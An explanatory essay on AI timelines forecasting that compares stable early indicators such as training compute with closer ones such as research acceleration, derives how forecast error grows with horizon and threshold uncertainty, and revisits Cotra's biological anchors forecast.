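# Stable trends and close indicators in AI forecasting: how to weigh and chain them

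## The variables between computing power and transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can directly measure how far away it is, so forecasters pick a quantity they can measure, extend its trend, and argue about the threshold, which is the value they assume the quantity will have when transformative AI arrives. The quantities they use range from the number of chips companies buy to the growth rate of the world economy.

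Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, lies near the start of that range. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. But a forecaster who knows how much compute will go into training a 2030 model still has to work out what that model will be able to do.

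Research acceleration, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, is much closer to the outcome. If AI already doubles that pace, few steps remain before it does the research unaided. But the data are limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. As Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

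So a forecaster can have a decade of data on something remote, or one contested reading of something close.

### The causal order

Most forecasters assume the variables follow roughly the order below. A link is an assumed or measured relation that converts a value of one variable into a value of the next. The last column lists what each link has to capture.

| Variable | What it measures | What the link to the next variable has to capture |
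|---|---|---|
| Spending and chips | Money going into AI hardware, and how much arithmetic a dollar buys | How much of the hardware companies give to training, rather than to experiments or to serving users |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that go into training one model | How much better larger training runs predict text |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a base model (one fresh from its first training on text) predicts text it has not seen; lower is better | How better prediction turns into skill at tasks |
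| Benchmark scores and time horizon | The share of test problems a model solves; the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% | Whether skill on tests carries over to work inside an AI company |
| Labour uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies what researchers or programmers get done | How far extra labour helps when computing power for experiments is scarce |
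| Research acceleration | The factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress | How fast better models spread through the economy, and what they change there |
| Economic output | Revenue of AI companies, or growth in world production | |

Forecasters predict different points in this order. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts nearly full automation of AI research. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy concerns AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Explosive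 growth, in which world output grows many times faster than it does now, comes later. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI in terms of such growth, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable.

The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. The target also determines how close a given variable is to it. Uplift in coding is almost part of the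 definition of an automated coder, but research acceleration, adoption by businesses and a good deal of physical work lie between coding uplift and a tenfold rise in economic growth.

### Two conversions along the way

Training compute leaves out a large part of progress, because better algorithms can reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They call this conservative and also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency.

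Effective compute depends on benchmark scores from further down the table, even though it looks like an early variable. To find that a new algorithm saves two thirds of the compute, researchers have to compare how much compute the old and new algorithms need to reach the same level of performance, and that requires a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason for now displaying the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead of effective compute. The ECI is a single score for each model, computed statistically from its results on many benchmarks. In the group's model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.

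Labour uplift and research acceleration are easy to confuse but differ greatly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If AI doubles the pace of progress while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. If *c* and *a* are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithmic gains, effective compute grows at *c* + *a*. Doubling that sum with *c* fixed requires algorithmic gains to grow at 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms threefold, this multiplier is about 3.3; with algorithms at sixfold, it is about 2.8. Cotra puts the multiplier at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

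Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a Cobb-Douglas form where output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With experiment compute unchanged, labour must then rise by the square of the multiplier, a factor of 4 to 9. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed by now is about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed exponent. If labour counted for one third instead of one half, it would have to rise by a factor of 8 to 27, before any allowance for harder ideas.

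### Trend stability and causal closeness

A variable's trend is more stable the longer its record is, the more closely it follows a simple curve, and the less often that curve has broken. Length is the easiest of these to compare. Genewein and colleagues trace the fall in the price of computation back six decades. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. For coding uplift, the AI Futures Project relies on two surveys of Anthropic employees seven months apart. The earlier survey gave a median of 1.25 among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one gave a geometric mean of 4. A simple curve can always be fitted exactly to two points, so they can't show how much the data scatter around a trend, and these two are also different types of average.

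Even a long, smooth trend may not continue. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing at its present rate through 2030, and in their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Slower growth in spending would therefore slow both factors of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, as well as every later variable in the chain.

A variable is causally close to an outcome when few uncertain steps lie between them. The size of each step's uncertainty matters as well as the number of steps, because one guessed step can add more uncertainty than all the well-measured ones combined. In METR's simplified timelines model, the two most important uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI automates, not how fast compute will grow.

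The measurement problem remains even when a forecast has hardly any links. The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast of the automated coder assumes that the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put uplift in August 2026 at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months and the threshold at 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Uncertainty about present uplift affects this date more than uncertainty about the threshold. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds under four months, while lowering present uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest defensible value, adds nearly two years if the doubling time stays the same.

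Time horizon has the opposite problem. Outsiders can measure it on public models, but the same group does not know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite value would be enough.

### Closeness and earliness

A variable can be close to the outcome and still move too late to serve as a warning. World output is the extreme case. For anyone who defines transformative AI by economic growth, it is the outcome itself, with no links left to estimate. In 2020, Kokotajlo objected that AI might take over before world output accelerated at all, in which case anyone waiting for the growth statistics would have no time to act. The objection also applies to measures of takeoff, the transition from AI with large effects to AI far beyond human ability. Paul Christiano had proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in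 a single year, and Kokotajlo thought too many people had adopted this measure.

Research acceleration rises before world output does, but perhaps not long before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the probability of a figure that high by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes a company's human researchers dispensable, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, the closest indicator available gave between two and fourteen months' notice. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments are too slow for a world like this. They want governments to agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI substantially automating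 more than half of AI research.

### Feedback to the earlier variables

Variables lower in the table also affect those above them. AI that speeds up research leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute. That yields more capable AI, which speeds up research further. Revenue from AI also pays for more chips. Genewein and colleagues describe how such a loop could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They add that in finite systems friction usually bends such curves into an S-shape, and that nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research.

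This matters especially for stable trends. Humans did nearly all the research behind a decade of steady algorithmic progress, and a straight extrapolation implicitly assumes that they will continue to do so. How forecasters model the loop can also determine the answer before they have any data. For example, the model of Whitfill and colleagues is built so that AI cannot improve its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

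When AI speeds up AI research, it can distort the estimated link between two variables as well as the trend in either one. Until it corrected its model in August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that present progress matched what human researchers would have achieved alone. Once AI contributes, effective compute grows faster than that, so each observed gain in time horizon has taken more effective compute than the model allowed for. Applying the faster, AI-assisted growth to a relation fitted on the slower growth would have made the forecast date for the automated coder too early.

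### Why forecasters prefer one or the other

Forecasters who start from compute point to the causes behind the trend. Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from hardware economics, investors with money at stake make informed bets, and scaling laws, the curves relating compute to performance, have held fairly consistently. Genewein and colleagues call forecasting compute the "more tractable" half of the problem and concede that translating it into capability is hard. An early variable such as compute also changes before there is any sign of the outcome, which leaves time to prepare.

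Forecasters who start from uplift or acceleration argue that the uncertainty lies in the step from computing power to transformative AI, so it is better to measure something closer to the outcome. The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearer than that of time horizon or revenue, though it grants that time horizon is easier to measure. Cotra based her 2020 forecast on the training compute that transformative AI would need, but now considers METR's finding on acceleration the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Sarma and colleagues also value compute as an indicator, but consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

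Forecasters can also use each variable for a different purpose. The AI Futures Project's full model still uses effective compute to project progress over time, allowing for slower chip growth and for feedback from automated research. The group uses coding uplift to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They enter today's uplift and its rate of increase, and the model returns the level of capability at which AI can do the whole range of coding tasks.

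## How forecast error grows with time and with uncertain thresholds

A long record makes a forecast more accurate, and forecasters can measure by how much if they have enough old trends to test themselves on. AI has few such trends, but other technologies have many. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, polystyrene and milk, mostly using whatever series they could find. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This selection probably makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they should, because it relied on each technology's whole record, which nobody forecasting at the time would have had.

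### The backtest

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with a permanent effect. If solar modules end a year 10% more expensive than expected, the forecast for every later year rises by 10%. Someone who instead fits a straight line through the logarithms treats each deviation as temporary and expects costs to return to the line.

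A backtest fits a forecasting method to early data and scores it on later data. Farmer and Lafond did this for every technology and every feasible starting year. They averaged the five most recent yearly changes in log cost and projected that average up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is little data, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. To compare errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each error by their estimate of that technology's yearly noise.

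The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the random walk predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock recur the following year, so that a shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its initial size. Dividing 1.63² by the variance of a single year's change, 1 + 0.63², gives 1.9, which is close to the observed doubling. The adjusted model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. But they chose 63% because it fits the errors. Estimating the carry-over directly from the cost series gave an average of about 25%, which is too low to explain errors of that size. It is therefore safer to treat the doubling as a correction that worked on these data than to assume that 63% of a shock to technology costs really recurs the next year.

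The forecast for solar modules used 33 yearly changes, projected a continued fall of about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, the same calculation gives about 1%. In a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone, and the two usually missed in the same direction.

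### Two sources of error in a trend

Suppose the logarithm of some variable grows by *g* a year on average, with yearly noise of standard deviation *K*. A forecaster estimates *g* from *m* yearly changes, which takes *m* + 1 years of data, and extrapolates *τ* years ahead. The error is then

*τ* × (true growth − estimated growth) + the sum of the next *τ* shocks.

The future shocks are independent and each has variance *K*², so their sum has variance *K*²*τ*. The estimated growth rate is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and multiplying an error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². That gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent too, so the two variances add:

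expected squared error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term is bad luck after the date of the forecast, and it would be there even if the forecaster knew *g* exactly. The second comes from extending a slightly wrong slope. They are equal when *τ* = *m*, so once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the slope is the bigger problem. The bracket takes these values:

| Years ahead (*τ*) | *m* = 5 | *m* = 15 | Endless record |
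|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 15 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

Lengthening the record from 5 to 15 years cuts the squared error by a third for forecasts five years ahead and by half for forecasts fifteen years ahead, so a long record matters most for distant forecasts. With the noise of solar modules (*K* = 0.15 in natural logarithms), the typical error fifteen years ahead is a factor of 3.2 with the 5-year record and 2.3 with the 15-year record.

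Short records cause another problem, because the forecaster also has to estimate *K*. Relative to the estimated noise, the expected squared error grows by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it at *m* = 5, adds a sixth at *m* = 15, and makes it infinite at *m* = 3.

Measuring more often doesn't get round the problem of the slope. In a random walk, the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them, and everything in the middle cancels out. Tests of thirty models over two years pin down the noise far better than tests of three, but they pin down the slope no better. (If the scatter is mostly measurement error around a steady line, extra measurements do help. AI trends probably contain some of each.)

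### From an uncertain level to an uncertain date

All of this concerns the level a variable will have in a given year. Forecasters of transformative AI want a date, which also depends on the threshold. Let the logarithm of the threshold have variance *σ*². On a logarithmic chart the trend is a line of slope *g*, so if either the line or the threshold is off by some vertical distance, the crossing point moves sideways by that distance divided by *g*. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the arrival date is roughly

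[*σ*² + *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / *g*²,

where *τ* is now the number of years until the expected arrival.

The formula matches an exact result when the forecaster knows both the slope and the threshold. In that case, the time a continuous random walk takes to reach the threshold has variance *K*²*τ*/*g*², which is what the formula gives when *σ* is zero and the record is infinitely long. The exact distribution, however, has a longer tail on the late side than on the early side.

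Training compute grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the threshold has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the record covers ten years, and the expected arrival is five years away. The trend then contributes 0.04 × 7.5 = 0.3 to the variance in the numerator, and the threshold contributes 4. The arrival date has a standard deviation of 3.5 years. Perfect knowledge of the trend would lower that to 3.3 years, while halving the threshold's standard deviation would lower it to 1.9. More data on compute cannot reduce the threshold error, and thresholds are very uncertain in forecasts that start from compute.

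The faster a variable grows, the less an error in its threshold shifts the forecast date. An error of two orders of magnitude shifts the date by two years for effective compute, which grows by one order of magnitude a year, by 3.3 years for training compute, and by eleven years for compute per dollar, which grows 1.5-fold a year. Forecasters can therefore tolerate thresholds that are uncertain by a factor of a hundred, provided the variable is growing fast enough.

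Fast growth may reduce the trend's own error much less than it reduces the threshold error. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with the noise, *K*, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. By that relation, a technology that improves by 0.5 a year has about four times the noise of one that improves by 0.1. Measured in years, its threshold error is four fifths smaller, but its trend error is only about a sixth smaller. Farmer and Lafond had no theoretical reason to expect this pattern, and it may not hold for AI benchmarks.

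An error in the present level shifts a forecast as much as an equal error in the threshold, since only the gap between them matters. For time horizon, METR (2026) puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. An error of one doubling shifted a forecast by seven months at the older pace of growth, and shifts it by less than four at the tenfold annual growth given in *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post. Recent models have wider error bars. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range, or about a year of progress at the faster pace.

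According to the forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, METR's time horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. The post finds that correcting this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year. The shift is this small because, at tenfold growth a year, a tenfold error moves the date by one year, compared with nearly two at the older, slower pace.

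### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only while *g* stays constant. One trend break was the jump in the growth of time horizon from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a threshold a thousand times the present level is 3 years away instead of 5.8. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. That would be a second break within a few years.

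Farmer and Lafond's cost data contain several clear breaks, so the forecast errors they measured include the effects of breaks, even though they did not model them explicitly. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. That is encouraging for technology in general, but it doesn't show whether a break is coming in a particular AI trend.

The formula only partly accounts for error in *g*. The term *τ*²/*m* allows for a wrong slope, but the division by *g*² treats the slope as exact. This hardly matters for a near threshold and a long record, but it matters a lot for a distant threshold. Farmer and Lafond's relation gives noise of about 0.8 times the growth rate for fast-improving technologies. With that much noise and a record of five changes, the 95% range for *g* runs from 30% to 170% of the estimate. If the estimate puts arrival ten years away,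 the slope error alone gives a range from just under 6 years to about 33. The formula turns the same slope error into a symmetric range of 3 to 17 years, which is too early at both ends.

If *g* might be close to zero, the average waiting time stops being useful. Arrival takes longer than *t* years only if *g* is less than the gap divided by *t*, and for large *t* the probability of that can shrink as slowly as 1/*t*, which makes the average infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves an analogous result for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate. In its model, the explosion is certain if a growth exponent is above zero, but the average wait is infinite if the exponent could be arbitrarily close to zero. The median remains finite, which is a good reason to report it.

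Averaging the trends before reading off a date hides some of this uncertainty. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year and the threshold is three orders of magnitude away. The average path reaches it in four years, but the two possible paths reach it in six and three years, which average 4.5. Climate forecasters commonly read a crossing date off the average path, but de la Peña (2011), in *On a new approach for estimating threshold crossing times*, found that other estimators do better in various situations.

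A threshold usually comes from a link, such as an assumed relation between benchmark scores and useful work, and that link can also change over time. If developers start training models for a benchmark, for example, a given score will correspond to less useful work. If the logarithm of the threshold drifts by an unknown constant amount each year, with standard deviation *s*, the variance gains a term *s*²*τ*². With *s* at 0.2 orders of magnitude and arrival ten years off, that term corresponds to a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, as much as the whole threshold error in the compute example. The term grows with *τ* as the slope error does, but it does not depend on *m*, so a longer record of the variable does not reduce it.

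### How long a trend can be expected to last

A forecaster who has no idea what might end a trend can use the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this rule follows from modest assumptions. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely beforehand. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the high values, so the forecaster expects it to last longer even though its yearly chance of ending hasn't changed. Once the trend has lasted long enough, the probability that a trend of age *a* lasts another *τ* years is about *a*/(*a* + *τ*), which is one half when *τ* = *a*.

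This gives long records a second advantage. By this rule, the fall in the price of computation, which has lasted six decades, has an 86% chance of lasting another ten years, while a seven-year-old trend has a 41% chance.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule to AI progress as a whole. Counting the present trend from 2019, the post forecasts about seven more years of it, with a 22% chance of less than two. It argues against the claim that AI's exponential curve will flatten soon because every exponential curve must flatten eventually. Forecasters made that mistake with solar power, predicting year after year that installations were about to level off. But the post also notes that the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

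The 22% depends on two judgements: which version of the rule to use and when the trend began. It assumes that the median remaining life equals the age. Many people state the rule with the mean instead, which makes the survival probability the square of *a*/(*a* + *τ*) and raises the chance of a break within two years to 40%. Ord points out that the two versions can't both hold at every age. If a forecaster counts the time-horizon trend from a speed-up in 2024, the trend is about two years old, and even the median version gives a 50% chance of a break within two years.

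Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raised a more basic objection. The physicist J. Richard Gott had defended the rule by arguing that an observer is unlikely to be looking at a special moment in a thing's life. Caves replied that this holds for things picked without regard to their age, but once the observer knows the age, the prediction depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last. He illustrated this with 24 dogs owned by people in a university physics department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its present age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

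Ord agrees that the rule can be badly wrong about any single case, even though its overestimates and underestimates balance out over a whole population. He treats it as a starting estimate for someone who knows almost nothing else. Caves would use it only where there are no identifiable time scales, and AI has some. If investment grows 2.5-fold a year, for example, as Genewein and colleagues assume, spending would be about 600 times higher after seven more years, which a forecaster can compare with the money available. Ord also shows that the Lindy effect disappears if the chance of ending rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. A trend that needs exponentially more money and electricity every year may well be like this, in which case the rule overestimates how long it will last.

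## Training compute and the biological anchors forecast

Training compute has a longer record than most variables forecasters use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for 428 notable models released since 2010. By that fit, compute grows 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2 (Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.4). The earliest model in the sample, a small network from the University of Montreal, took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most in the sample. The sample ends in September 2025, so the fit does not cover 2026.

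Individual models lie far from the line, and the release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in log compute. In 2023 alone, the sample runs from 5 × 10¹⁶ operations for PeptideBERT, a biology model, to 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Forecasters of transformative AI care mostly about the largest models, whose training compute has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

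If the 2010–2025 trend continues, uncertainty about its slope adds little uncertainty to the forecast. Compute rises by five orders of magnitude in 7.0 years at 5.2-fold annual growth and in 7.9 years at 4.3-fold. But compute trends have broken before. Training runs began growing much faster around 2010, just before the record starts. Epoch AI also found that an earlier OpenAI analysis had overestimated the growth of compute, and that there were signs its trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

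There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. The cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, so four more years would multiply it by 150. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will double each year relative to the supply of new chips, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI still expects the trends to last through 2030. In a report for Google DeepMind, it judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks in chips, power and data. Whitfill and colleagues are less sure about the compute trend.

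### Forecasts from the human brain

To predict a date from compute growth, a forecaster needs a threshold, which is traditionally based on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, which he revised to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000 Legg predicted the late 2020s. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, described in Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), combined an estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029.

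Moravec's first forecast failed even though the trend behind it held. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, computers reached his projected 2010 speed two years early. His figure for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second, was a hundredth of a later central estimate, but correcting it would have delayed the forecast by only a few years. His larger error was counting the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one.

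In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected when someone could pay for it.

The main estimates assume the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, because it has about 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire roughly once a second and do about one operation per firing. Cotra raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to allow for AI being less efficient than the brain. At about ten operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

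Scaling laws then give a training requirement of about *H* × 10³⁰ operations. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be about a second for guessing the next word and years for running a company. Cotra considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

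Three further estimates use a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. Cotra called all six "biological anchors".

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, *H* from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
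| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animals have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The short and long horizons together get 35%, but summaries of the report differ on which gets more. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

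The evolution figure multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ operations per second per animal, treating every animal as a nematode. The lifetime anchor multiplies a billion seconds by 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives only 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, partly because a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program trained with about 10²³ operations, had a good chance of being transformative.

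The second half of the calculation extends three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years.
- The price of computation, about a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

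In a rough calculation for the medium horizon, the price of compute has halved twice by 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. With better algorithms, these are equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 2020 efficiency, which is still 7.3 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Together the three trends raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude, so it reaches the threshold 19 years later, in 2044. Cotra's full calculation, which includes the higher anchors and the uncertainty within each anchor, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 moved her own forecast to 2040.

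### The error in the growth rate

In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compared the forecast with what had happened since, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra had come close on spending and chip prices but had ignored the lengthening of training runs. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%, or threefold. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year.

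Crox put the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's takeoff model, a successor to Cotra's, and got 2030 instead of 2043. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same date. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, 11 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon threshold. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches that threshold by 2031. So the new growth rates can explain most of the twenty-year difference between Cotra's median and many present forecasts, even if the threshold stays the same.

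Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and found that the requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no model can do yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

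That adjustment explains only about 30% of the error on a log scale. A halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold growth a year, still far short of threefold. The rest of the error comes from using AlexNet as the benchmark. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

Paul Christiano had described a similar effect in chess. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but nobody could have scaled up the 1995 algorithms to play at the 2015 level. The measured value of better algorithms depends on the performance level used for the comparison, and for transformative AI that level is beyond any existing system.

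Cotra published tools for changing the inputs, but they didn't show how much the forecast depended on algorithms. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten changed several inputs at once and shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.5 years. The median still moved later, from 2052 to about 2065, because lower spending and slower price declines outweighed the faster algorithmic progress. The actual halving time is under eight months. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that the model used single values where it should have used distributions that could change over time. The original model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median that forecasters gave in 2026.

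### The threshold is still unknown

None of this tests the anchors. A corrected forecast of about 2030 agrees with other forecasts, but those could be wrong too, and some come from models derived from Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten concludes that it is still hard to tell whether Cotra's weighted average was sound or lucky. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

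Grok 4 is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, the lowest one. After five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations are equivalent to about 10²⁹ at 2020 efficiency, ten times that anchor's median, yet it did not transform the world. This is only a small update, since Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5%. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2033.

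METR's time horizons measure how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's *H* concerns what it takes to train the model. Astral Codex Ten also uses METR's time horizons to argue that a horizon of seconds is too short for *H*, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains why the two can differ. A model that learns to write a good next sentence can produce a long essay by repeating that step, without ever training on whole essays. If models trained mainly on short steps can do hours of work, that is evidence for the short horizon and a lower threshold. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks makes this evidence harder to interpret, because it exposes models to longer horizons during training.

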